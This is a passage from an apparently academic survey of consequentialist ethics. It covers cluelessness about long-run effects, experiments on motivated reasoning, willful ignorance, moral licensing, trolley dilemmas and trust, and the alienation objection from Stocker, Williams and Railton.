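Lenman had anticipated the appeal to equal probabilities and rejected it. The appeal relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no more reason to expect one than another. This principle can give contradictory answers. Suppose you know only that a book's cover has a single colour. The chance that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one fifth if they are red, blue, green, yellow and black.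 Greaves replies that some restricted version of the principle must be sound, because doctors and scientists rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials, but she admits that nobody knows how to state the restrictions.

Other defenders of consequentialism think Lenman's argument would fail even if people were completely clueless. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares it with the sceptical argument that nobody can know anything about the external world. Most philosophers don't conclude from scepticism that there is no external world, and Dorsey thinks ignorance of results should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism does. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that what matters is a separate question from whether people can reliably track it. These replies may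 save consequentialism as a standard of rightness, but they don't help people decide what to do.

### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks some cases are much harder, because people have specific reasons to expect large indirect effects, both good and bad, and no clear way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Charity evaluators mainly count the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. But a child who survives will add to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children of her own. Parents may also have fewer children when fewer children die. So the donation may change the size of the population, and people disagree about whether a larger one would be good. Governments have also made serious mistakes by relying on confident population projections,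 as China's did.

Foreign funding for health services may also lead citizens to put less pressure on their own government to provide them. Greaves can't cancel these possibilities against each other, as she did with the two dictators, because the arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, put numbers on a similar choice. You can give to the malaria charity, which will save a child, or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which will grant a wish to a critically ill child. Saving the child is worth 10 units and the wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if people run out of resources and 50 if they don't. If you pay for the wish, the chance of running out is 30%, so the expected value is

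1 + (0.3 × −100) + (0.7 × 50) = 6

If you save the child, the population may grow, and you can only narrow the chance of running out to between 30% and 80%. The expected value of saving the child is then between 15 and −60, and saving the child comes out ahead only if the chance is below 36%. The decision depends on a few percentage points in a number that nobody can estimate, and the large, obvious difference between a life and a wish hardly affects it.

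Their solution is to ignore, or "bracket", the effects you are clueless about. In this example, you would ignore the future, compare 10 with 1, and give to the malaria charity. They develop two versions. In the bottom-up version, you leave out every beneficiary for whom you can't tell which option is better, then add up the effects on everyone else. In the top-down version, you look for the largest groups for which you can tell which option is better. They favour the top-down version because the bottom-up one can rank an option lower even when that option would turn out better whatever happened. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) takes up the bottom-up version as a person-centred response to cluelessness.

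Both versions can rank options in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Someone with such preferences might pay a little for each swap and end up with her original option and less money. Kollin and colleagues answer that a person can avoid this by applying bracketing to whole sequences of choices.

Bracketing matches what most donors would do, but utilitarians may find it hard to justify. They believe that future people count as much as present ones, and in the example most of the possible benefit and harm would fall on future people. It isn't obvious that not knowing how an act will affect them is a reason to choose as if they didn't exist.

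Greaves is unsure how much complex cluelessness should bother anyone. People face it when they choose a career, decide whether to have children or consider giving up caffeine, and most of them eventually use their judgement and act. Donors who feel paralysed may be overreacting. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

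### Simple methods for hard questions

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, worry about decisions as small as when to get out of bed. A philosopher who gets up early may write more, and there is a tiny chance that people will still be reading her in two thousand years. With enough future lives at stake, tiny chances can dominate an expected-value calculation. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that reducing the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point was worth at least a hundred million lives. If getting up early had a 10^−16 chance of preventing a catastrophe and sleeping in had a 10^−14 chance, she ought to sleep in, but nobody can tell such probabilities apart.

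Thorstad and Mogensen don't think a person who is clueless about the effects of going to work can solve the problem by gathering more evidence. They argue that she would also be clueless about the effects of gathering it, and that it would make her late. They also reject rules for making decisions with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. One such rule permits any act that is best on at least one probability in the range. If the range is wide enough, the rule would permit her to skip work and spend the day poisoning pigeons in the park.

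Their solution, which resembles Bales's distinction, is to separate what to do from how to decide. They think people can often answer the second question when they can't answer the first. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models, including models of long-term effects. Someone with $500 should let a larger organisation decide or, if that is impossible, do some quick research. Someone deciding when to get up should think briefly about the day ahead and ignore the distant future.

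Simple methods obviously save time, but Thorstad and Mogensen argue that they can also be more accurate. Statisticians divide the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is a method's tendency to predict too high or too low on average. Variance is how much its predictions change when someone fits it to different data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you predict how many miles a car will last using only its make and model. The irreducible error might be 5, the bias 3 and the variance 4, for a total error of 18 (the bias is squared before adding). If you also include the driver's weight and a dozen other details, the bias might fall to 2 while the variance rises to 12, for a total of 21. The extra information makes the prediction worse because the method picks up accidental patterns in the data.

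People who have heard of only one of two tennis players do well by predicting that the one they know will win, and they can find out whether he did. Nobody has compared two ways of deciding by their effects after a thousand years. *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a forum post that discusses Thorstad and Mogensen's paper, asks why a method that works on a small scale should also work over the very long term. Thorstad and Mogensen can explain why a sensible person doesn't try to calculate the distant effects of getting up early, but they have a harder time showing that ignoring those effects leads to better results.

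### Whether rules escape the problem

Consequentialists can't avoid the problem of cluelessness by following rules instead of guessing what each act will eventually do. They justify the rule against lying, for example, by its results, and they don't know the rule's distant results any more than they know those of a single lie.

General rules may be more exposed to complex cluelessness than single acts are. When an employee lies to her boss, she has no reason to expect most of the distant effects to be better or worse than those of telling the truth, as with helping the old lady. But if a whole society accepts a rule of honesty, people can trade and cooperate more easily. They will probably become richer and develop technology faster, which could lead to better medicine, deadlier weapons or both. Hooker has to include these effects when he compares moral codes, and if two codes are close in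 value, a small disagreement about the distant future could reverse their ranking.

Moore would reply that some rules preserve civilised society, which people need to achieve anything very good. This argument requires less foresight than a full comparison of codes, but it assumes, as Moore recognised, that human life is worth continuing. Most people will accept that assumption, but Moore admitted that he could not prove universal murder would be bad, because nobody had conclusively refuted the pessimists who think existence is on the whole an evil.

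Rules, such as one against lying, have a track record of near effects, which a particular lie lacks. They keep this advantage if people set aside the distant future or assume that its effects are equally likely to favour either option. But someone who calculates case by case can treat the distant future the same way. So ignorance of near effects supports rules over case-by-case calculation, while ignorance of distant effects gives little support to either.

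Kant and Anscombe are in a stronger position, since their prohibitions don't depend on forecasts. Ross would also keep a promise without knowing what it would lead to in a hundred years. But as Greaves points out, any plausible moral theory gives some weight to results. Ross recognised a duty to do good for others, and someone choosing between two charities to fulfil it needs to know which does more good.

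Cluelessness is most damaging to plans that do definite harm now for a distant benefit. Thorstad and Mogensen allow that people are not equally clueless about everything, and suggest that we may be reasonably certain that nuclear disarmament would improve the long-term future. But if a man plans to defraud his customers and spend the money on a better world in fifty years, they lose their money whether or not the plan works, and he has to be right about a long series of events for it to work. If there are ten events and he has a 90% chance of being right about each, his plan has about a one in three chance of working as he expects.

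## What experiments show about bias and trust

A man planning such a fraud would probably think his chances were better than one in three. Hooker and Yudkowsky expect people in his position to misjudge the odds in their own favour, and Hooker expects others to stop relying on anyone known to reason this way. Psychologists and economists have tested versions of both claims, mostly with small sums of money and imaginary emergencies. Some of the best-known results have held up well, but others did not replicate, and at least one famous paper on dishonesty relied on fabricated data.

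### Reaching the conclusion one wants

In motivated reasoning, people bias their thinking toward the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that this has limits, because people try to find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, though they search their memories selectively for it. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university remembers her good marks more easily than her bad ones. If she can't find enough support, she reluctantly accepts that she may do badly.

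In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. The claim was not about men, and how much coffee they drank made no such difference.

Kunda also reviewed evidence on what reduces bias. People who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But in experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, this worked only if people were told before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements. That is a reason to place more trust in officials who know from the start that they will have to publish their reasoning than in someone who works out a justification in private and shows it to others later.

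Researchers still find it hard to prove that a wish caused a particular mistake. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain that people usually already believe what they want to be true. A supporter of a policy who dismisses a critical study may be protecting his hopes, or he may have seen good evidence that the policy works. In a 2024 experiment, Celniker and Ditto asked people separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of an invented study, some knowing its results and some not. Beliefs and wishes both influenced their judgements. The experiment doesn't fully separate beliefs from wishes, since someone may believe that a policy works because he wants it to.

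### Choosing not to know

A person can also calculate honestly but control what goes into the calculation. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested this with a game. One student, the "dictator", chose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid them $5 each. Of 19 dictators, 14 (74%) chose B.

Another 32 dictators knew what they would earn but not what the stranger would. The payments were equally likely to follow either column of this table.

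| Option | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | Dictator $6, stranger $1 | Dictator $6, stranger $5 |
| B | Dictator $5, stranger $5 | Dictator $5, stranger $1 |

A dictator could click a button, for free, to find out which column applied. Fourteen of the 32 dictators (44%) never clicked, and 86% of those chose A. Among the dictators who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 25% chose A.

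A dictator who hasn't clicked can defend A on utilitarian grounds because it has the higher expected value. The two payments add up to $7 or $11 under A, for an average of $9, and to $10 or $6 under B, for an average of $8. But a dictator who clicks can choose B in the first case and A in the second, which raises the average to $10.50, so someone calculating impartially would click. Someone who wants the extra dollar can instead avoid the information, do the sum correctly and reach the answer that suits him.

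The original samples were small, but the finding has replicated well, and the paper carried no retraction notice in 2024. Larson and Capra's (2009) comment on *Exploiting moral wiggle room* confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 published studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) stayed ignorant, with the share ranging from 16% to 73%. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a larger meta-analysis covering 6,531 people, found that 40% avoided the information and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people had the information from the start.

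Some people stay ignorant because they aren't paying attention, not because they want an excuse, and others may sincerely think that fairness asks less of them when they are unsure what their choice will do. The design of the experiment also affects how many people stay ignorant. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, far fewer did so when they had to choose between knowing and not knowing, and fewer still when they would see the payments unless they declined. Grossman and Hua also report studies in Norway and with charitable donations that found no effect. But inattention alone doesn't explain why so many people in the original game preferred not to look, since people readily gave up a dollar when they could see what it would do for someone else.

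Yudkowsky hopes that people who know about such weaknesses will protect themselves in advance. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility*, studied whether they do, in experiments with more than 9,000 participants. Participants advised others on which product to choose and could earn a commission for recommending one of them. They could ask to judge the products before learning which one paid the commission, or to learn about the commission first, which made it easier to talk themselves into recommending that product. About 30% preferred to judge the products first, which limited their bias, while over 40% preferred to learn about the commission first, even when it cost them money.

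People who asked for protection from their own bias gave less self-serving advice only if the researchers gave them the order they had asked for. This is encouraging for anyone willing to adopt an injunction, but the people who most need one may be among the 40%.

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people can notice that they are favouring a belief for moral reasons and think they are right to do so. If so, telling someone that devotion to a good cause has biased their forecast may not persuade them to change it.

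### Lying for someone else

A consequentialist who lies for a good cause might object that these experiments concern selfish people. Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy (2012) studied lies that help someone else. One student could send another a false message that changed what both earned. About a third lied when doing so would cost them $1 and earn the other student $10, compared with about two-thirds when it would earn each student $10.

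If only the money counts, act consequentialism favours lying in both cases. Many people refused anyway, including about a third of those who could have helped both students at nobody's expense. The other student's gain was the same in both cases, but lying was about twice as common when the liar gained too. This means that "I lied to help her" is often only part of the explanation, though it does not show that anyone deceived themselves.

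People also lie a great deal when they share the proceeds. Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi (2015) had pairs of people roll dice in private. The first player reported a number, the second saw it before rolling and reporting his own, and both earned money if the numbers matched. Honest reports would match about 17% of the time, but pairs who profited equally reported matches 82% of the time. A separate team led by Jessica Wouda repeated the experiment in 2017 and also found widespread lying. Each player could justify lying as a favour to his partner, but the experiment can't distinguish that motive from greed.

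Two well-known methods of making people more honest failed in later experiments. Lisa Shu and colleagues reported in 2012 that people lie less on a form if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. Later experiments didn't find this effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after outside researchers showed that data from its field study, about car mileage, had been fabricated. Another study had found that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues tested this in 25 laboratories with 5,786 people in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. In the original study, people given the reminder claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles on average. In the main replication analysis, they claimed 0.11 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A quick reminder of a moral rule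 apparently doesn't restrain people, though knowing the rule may.

### Are rules any harder to bend?

Evidence that people bend their estimates supports relying on rules only if people bend rules less easily. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, points out that people can deceive themselves about which norm applies as well as about the facts, and describes two experiments in which they seem to have done so.

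In the economist James Konow's experiment, everyone stuffed the same number of letters into envelopes, but some people arbitrarily earned more credit per letter. Dictators who had earned the higher rate then divided the combined earnings with a partner and kept 59% on average. When they later divided money between two strangers in the same situation, with nothing to gain themselves, they still gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. People who had not first made a decision about their own money split it equally. The dictators had apparently come to believe that the higher rate justified a larger share. Spiekermann admits that some may instead have identified with the stranger in their own former position.

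In an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, a proposer suggested how to split $10 with a receiver. The proposer could offer an equal split, keep $8 and offer $2, or toss a coin to choose between those two splits. Almost everyone thought the equal split was fair and the $8–$2 split was unfair, but 81% of proposers considered the coin toss fair, compared with only 51% of receivers. Proposers guessed that 76% of receivers would consider it fair.

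These are vague norms, and "be fair" allows more than one reading. People seem to treat a definite instruction differently. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports experiments with 14,034 participants. In the simplest one, participants moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, while their payment shrank every second. The rule was to wait for the light to turn green. Waiting cost about half the money, nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Even so, 70% waited. When participants first had to answer questions that made the cost plain, 58% waited.

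A definite rule makes a violation easy to recognise, though it doesn't stop everyone from breaking it. The participants who crossed on red could hardly have told themselves that they were waiting. People can also become less likely to follow a rule as they see others break it, an effect that *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) reports in a similar task. In the traffic-light experiment, most participants gave up money to obey a rule that did nobody any good, which Smart would have called rule-worship. This result should worry anyone who wants people to follow rules for the sake of results.

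These experiments can't show how much harder rules are to bend than forecasts, because nobody has tested the same people with the same temptation under both a definite rule and an instruction to estimate results. They do suggest that a rule's wording matters a great deal. "Divide the money fairly" may be no harder to bend than a forecast, while "don't take more than half" probably is harder.

### Does doing good excuse doing harm?

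Someone who keeps a running total of the good he does might think he has earned the right to do some harm. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for cases where people who have behaved well then feel free to behave worse. In the original experiments, which Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published in 2001, people who were first given a chance to choose a Black candidate for one job were then more likely to say that another job suited a white person. A meta-analysis of 91 studies with 7,397 participants found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which psychologists consider fairly small.

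Later tests have been much less favourable. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results lowered the average effect to 0.18 by one method and to slightly below zero by another. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports experiments with 105, 150 and 940 people, none of which confirmed that writing about their own good qualities makes people less generous. One large replication project did find Monin and Miller's effect, but it was smaller. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated one of Monin and Miller's studies with 932 people and found almost no effect for ethnicity and the opposite effect for gender.

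Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated randomly chosen studies of licensing, the effect in which people who have done one good thing become less likely to do another. Their samples were two and a half times as large as the originals. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the replications. In 20% of the replications, people who had done one good thing were more likely to do another, and the rest showed no clear effect.

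Moral licensing may still occur when other people are watching. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for publication bias, it estimated the effect at 0.51 standard deviations when someone was watching and about zero when nobody was. This could explain why the replications by Donnelly and colleagues, which all took place online, found so little licensing. If Rotella and colleagues are right, people use good deeds mainly to protect their reputations, and there is little evidence that they privately use them to excuse bad acts.

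### Who would push the man off the footbridge?

Most research on "utilitarian" thinking uses sacrificial dilemmas. According to Greene's dual-process theory, people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge are usually following a quick emotional reaction, and those who agree have usually overridden it by reasoning. In 2008 Greene and colleagues tested this on 82 students, some of whom had to watch for the number 5 in a stream of digits while they answered. The extra task slowed "utilitarian" answers by about three-quarters of a second and didn't slow the others. But the task didn't change how many people gave each answer, so the study supports the theory less strongly than many summaries suggest.

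Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig (2011) found that people under time pressure gave fewer utilitarian answers. But in a much larger test, Gustav Tinghög and colleagues (2016) gave trolley-style dilemmas to more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that neither time pressure nor mental load affected their answers. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked people for an immediate answer and then let them think again. Most of those who finally chose to save the larger number had chosen it at once, so for many people saving more lives is itself an intuition.

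Thinking longer may not make people more consequentialist either. An experiment described in Kara-Yakoubian's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (2025) asked people to think about the reasons for their choices, which made them more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. In Bartels's *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, people's answers also changed depending on whether a dilemma drew attention to a rule or to the consequences. So the evidence doesn't support a simple division between thoughtful consequentialists and emotional rule-followers.

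In 2011, Bartels and the psychologist David Pizarro gave 208 students a set of sacrificial dilemmas and several personality questionnaires. The students who were most willing to sacrifice one person to save several also scored higher on psychopathy, on Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and on a sense that life is meaningless. Bartels and Pizarro concluded that researchers had chosen a bad test of moral thinking, because it gives the same score to someone who cares about everyone and someone who doesn't much mind harming people. They did not conclude that utilitarians are psychopaths. A later meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found that the link with psychopathy was real but small.

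One way to separate such people is to add cases in which harming someone does little good. Suppose Ann and Ben both refuse 40% of the sacrifices that would save more lives, so they look equally utilitarian. Ann also refuses every harm that isn't worth it, but Ben refuses only half of them. A method called process dissociation gives each of them two scores:

concern for results = refusals when harm does little good − refusals when harm saves more lives

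aversion to harm = refusals when harm saves more lives ÷ (1 − concern for results)

| | Refuses when harm saves more lives | Refuses when harm does little good | Concern for results | Aversion to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% | 100% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.44 |

Ann strongly dislikes harming people but will do it if it saves enough lives. Ben doesn't much mind harming people, whether or not it saves lives. Paul Conway, Greene and colleagues used this method in 2018 and found that antisocial traits were associated with a weaker aversion to harm, not with a greater concern for results.

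The scores depend heavily on answers like Ben's, which look perverse. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2021) criticises a more elaborate version of the method for depending on such answers. Ben may have read the story differently from the researchers and thought that the harm would do some good. If people with psychopathic traits interpret ambiguous stories differently, researchers may mistake this for a difference in values.

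### Harming one and helping everyone

Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and their colleagues made a more basic objection to the dilemmas. Utilitarians believe they should care equally about everyone, and being willing to push a man off a bridge is at most one result of that belief. In 2015 Kahane's group found that people who gave "utilitarian" answers in sacrificial dilemmas tended to donate less to charity and identify less with humanity as a whole. They were no more likely than others to think people should make sacrifices for distant strangers.

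The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, published in 2018, measures two attitudes separately. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm some people in order to help more. Impartial beneficence is the belief that people should promote everyone's well-being equally, even at great personal sacrifice. One statement used to measure it is that people are morally required to give up a leg if that is the only way to save a stranger in an emergency. Among ordinary people the two attitudes were largely independent, and impartial beneficence tended to accompany greater empathy and instrumental harm less. But moral philosophers who scored high on one attitude tended to score high on the other, as one would expect of people who accept or reject utilitarianism as a whole.

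Even a good measure of attitudes might not predict what someone would do. Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) brought students into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They told each student that the five mice would get a painful but harmless shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. (No mouse received a shock.) Of 192 students, 84% pressed the button. Among 83 others who only imagined the situation, 66% said they would press it. The students' earlier answers to standard dilemmas about people did not predict who pressed the button.

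The mouse experiment gives good reason to doubt that someone's answer to the footbridge dilemma reveals how they make decisions. It doesn't make all hypothetical questions worthless, because the standard dilemmas involved killing people while the real choice involved briefly hurting mice, and some students may have suspected a trick.

These dilemmas therefore offer little evidence about committed consequentialists. Most people who answer them have never adopted a moral theory. A psychopathic student may agree to push the man because he doesn't care about him, while a follower of Hare may refuse because she thinks people should keep a strong reluctance to kill. Researchers would usually score his answer as utilitarian, but not hers. The experiments also stipulate exactly what each act will lead to, so they can't measure how well people forecast results or whether self-interest biases their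 forecasts, which are the questions that matter in the dispute about calculating outcomes.

### Whom people trust

Dilemma answers are more useful for studying how people judge those who give them. Everett, Pizarro and the psychologist Molly Crockett describe nine experiments they ran with more than 2,400 participants in an article for the Oxford Martin School. Participants thought that people who refused to sacrifice one person to save several others were more trustworthy than people who agreed to. In a trust game, a player decides how much money to hand to a partner, who profits from it and may give some back. Participants handed more money to partners who refused the sacrifice, and were more confident of getting it back.

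But partners who agreed to the sacrifice and said they found the decision difficult were trusted as much as those who refused. This fits Hare's view that someone who breaks a good rule for a good reason should still feel bad about it. Everett and colleagues suggest that seeing this difficulty reassures people that the decision-maker takes moral rules seriously. They also think this helps explain why people are reluctant to let machines make moral decisions.

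Helping everyone equally has a different effect, which depends on the person's role. In four further studies with 2,086 people, published in 2018, Everett, Crockett and others compared people who favoured their own family or friends with people who gave strangers equal weight. Participants preferred the first group as friends, spouses and bosses, but not as political leaders. A friend might reasonably worry about someone who would skip her birthday to do slightly more good elsewhere, while voters have less reason to want a president who puts his friends first.

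A much larger experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 23,929 participants in 22 countries, confirmed the difference for leaders (Everett et al., 2021). Some participants read about leaders who would sacrifice some people's interests for the greater good, for example by giving scarce ventilators to younger patients. Others read about leaders who would send medicine wherever in the world it was needed most, instead of keeping it for their own citizens. Participants rated how much they trusted each leader, or chose which one should control a charitable donation that the leader could have kept. On both measures, participants trusted leaders less for supporting the sacrifice and more for supporting impartial help. Utilitarians who support impartial help may therefore have an advantage in public life.

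The donation gave the choice a real consequence, but participants knew the leaders only from a statement or two. A leader who has governed well for years might lose less trust by giving the ventilators to the young.

### Predictability and excuses

If Hooker is right that cooperation needs assurance, predictability should explain at least some of the distrust. Martin Harry Turpin and colleagues (2021) tested this in six studies with 1,988 Americans and 81 members of the Dani, an indigenous people of Papua. Participants thought someone who sacrificed one person to save five was less predictable and less moral than someone who let the five come to harm. When the researchers made the person who sacrificed one seem more predictable, participants no longer preferred the person who let the five come to harm. This is the most direct experimental support for Hooker's argument, but predictability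 can't be the whole explanation, since people also read dilemma answers as signs of empathy.

*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why societies might refuse even good excuses. In the model, people are supposed to contribute to a common project. For some, a real hardship makes contributing wasteful, but others can't always tell whether a hardship is real. Everyone then has to decide whom to trust.

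In an invented group of 1,000 people, 200 have a real hardship, and 60% of those 200 would repay trust. Of the 800 without a hardship, 30%, or 240 people, shirk if they might get away with it, and none of them would repay trust. In this example, trusting someone is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is at least half.

If 40% of the shirkers can pass for people in hardship, 96 of them join the 200 real cases. Of these 296 people, 120, or 41%, would repay trust, so it is safer to distrust anyone who offers an excuse. If only 10% of the shirkers can pass, 24 of them join the real cases. Then 120 of 224 people, or 54%, would repay trust, and it makes sense to be lenient. Rigid rules waste effort when someone has a good excuse, but they sustain cooperation where excuses are easy to fake.

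"I calculated that breaking my promise was for the best" is one of the easiest excuses to fake, because other people can't see the calculation or the wish behind it. The model predicts rigid rules among strangers and more flexible ones among families and friends, who can check each other's stories. This is a theoretical argument rather than an experiment, and it leaves out ways that real people rebuild trust. It also doesn't fit easily with the finding that people particularly want friends who aren't impartial, though being loyal to a friend is different from holding her to a rigid rule.

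These experiments measure what others believe about people who reject sacrifices, not whether those people deserve more trust. Such beliefs still matter to Hooker's argument, because people who are distrusted lose chances to cooperate even if they would have kept their word. This counts most against consequentialists who announce that they decide case by case. Someone who follows Hare and keeps her promises for years can earn trust like anyone else, unless others suspect that she is waiting for a case important enough to justify breaking one.

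### Testing the main question

None of these researchers assigned people to calculate or to follow rules over a long series of real decisions and then compared the results. Such an experiment is possible on a small scale. Each participant could promise a partner a certain share of the money in each round, then manage real money for the partner and a charity over 50 rounds. Keeping the promise would do the most good in most rounds, but in a few, breaking it would send much more to the charity. The participant would have to judge from incomplete information which kind of round it was, and would sometimes earn a bonus for breaking the promise.

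The researchers would randomly assign participants to one of three methods: estimating the results each time, always keeping the promise, or keeping it unless the charity's gain passed a limit fixed beforehand. Half of the partners would know their participant's method and could refuse to hand over money. The researchers would judge each method by the total benefit to everyone, including what was lost when partners refused.

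Changing how often real exceptions occur would test Heiner's formula, and removing the bonus would show how much of the calculators' error comes from self-interest. If the calculators did worse only when a bonus was available, corrupted reasoning, which is Yudkowsky's concern, would look more important than ignorance. If they did worse only when partners knew their method, the main problem would be assuring partners. If they did better throughout, that would count against all the critics of calculation. A result from 50 rounds with small stakes might not apply to a man deciding whether to defraud thousands of customers, but it would at least compare the methods in dispute.

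## What constant optimising does to a person

A 50-round experiment could show which method does more good, but it would be too short to show how years of calculating affect people. Many philosophers think people who calculate for years would lose much of what makes life good, including things that utilitarians themselves want people to have. They call this loss alienation, which means becoming estranged from one's relationships, projects or feelings by viewing them as means to the general good.

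### Reasons a friend doesn't want to hear

Suppose a friend visits you in hospital. When you thank him for his concern, he tells you that he didn't come out of concern. He had worked out that, because the soup kitchen had enough volunteers, he could do the most good by cheering you up. This version of the story comes from *The Alienation Objection*, an article in an online textbook on utilitarianism. Stocker (1976) told the original in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* and used it against duty-based theories as well, since a friend who came only out of duty would be no more welcome.

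Your friend's reasoning would still be why he came, even if he kept it to himself. Stocker argues that people should be moved by what they value. If your friend thinks only the total good matters and acts on that, he misses out on friendship, one of the good things he is supposed to promote. If he comes because he likes you, he gets the friendship, but his motive no longer matches what he believes justifies the visit. Stocker called this split "schizophrenia", in the loose sense of a divided mind.

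Some splits of this kind are harmless, as when a man eats dinner because he is hungry but defends the habit as healthy. The split matters more in friendship because friends care why we do things for them.

Williams made a similar point about a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. She might hope that his full reason for saving her is that she is his wife. If he also needs the thought that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has had "one thought too many" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, 2006).

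Hare could reply that a well-trained husband would dive in and think about the general rule later. But Williams was talking about the man's reason "fully spelled out", not just what went through his head at the time. His example works best when the choice is between two people. If the husband had to leave a busload of children to drown to save his wife, she might well want him to have the extra thought.

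### George and Jim

Williams developed his main objection in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), using two invented cases. In the first, George is a chemist in poor health who can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such scruples and will probably do the research with more enthusiasm.

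Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, chosen at random, as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one villager himself. If he accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg Jim to accept.

Williams thinks a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. For a utilitarian, it makes no difference in itself whether I cause a death or fail to stop someone else from causing it. Williams calls this negative responsibility. On this view, if Jim lets Pedro shoot the villagers, he is as responsible for their deaths as if he had shot them all himself.

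Williams argues that a utilitarian can't soften the verdicts by counting how bad George and Jim would feel afterwards. If taking the job is best before anyone counts George's distress, then by utilitarian standards his distress rests on a mistake. A utilitarian who counts distress of that kind would also have to count the discomfort bigots feel at the sight of a harmless minority, and might have to recommend removing the minority. George takes his revulsion as a sign that the work is wrong. If he learned to treat it as a mere discomfort to be weighed with the other outcomes, he would lose touch with part of his moral character.

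Williams extends the argument from feelings to commitments, by which he means the causes, people or pursuits around which someone has built a life. A utilitarian must be ready to drop any of these whenever other people's plans mean that dropping it would produce a better outcome. George has opposed these weapons for years, but on the utilitarian view he should help make them because a stranger would otherwise do it faster. Williams calls this demand "an attack on his integrity", using integrity to mean wholeness, the connection between a person's actions and his own convictions.

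Williams objected to how utilitarians reach their answers, because they think Jim has nothing left to consider once he has compared one death with twenty. He was not offering George and Jim as two counterexamples, as readers often assume. He thought George would be right to refuse, but he supposed that the utilitarian was "probably right" about Jim.

This is a fair description of someone who decides everything by calculation, but Williams's argument supports keeping bad commitments as well as good ones. Peter Railton, an American philosopher who defends consequentialism, points out that women's demands for equality disrupted projects that many men had built their lives around. Those men were alienated too, but their loss was hardly a good reason for women to wait. The people the rival chemist's weapons might kill also have lives and commitments, and George would not protect them by keeping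 his integrity.

### Railton's two husbands

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Railton tries to show that a consequentialist can avoid most of this damage. He begins with the example of John, who takes wonderful care of his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help others when they are especially well placed to do so. He knows Anne's needs better than anyone and enjoys meeting them, and life would be awful if people didn't take special care of those they love. Everything he says is kind, but Anne might be hurt to hear it, because he seems to look at her, and even at his own affection for her, from a distance.

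Railton also describes a woman called Helen, who has supported her friend Lisa through a long depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen replies that Lisa deserved it after all she had done for Helen, and that she would do the same in return. Lisa may find this chilly too, although Helen talks about duties rather than results.

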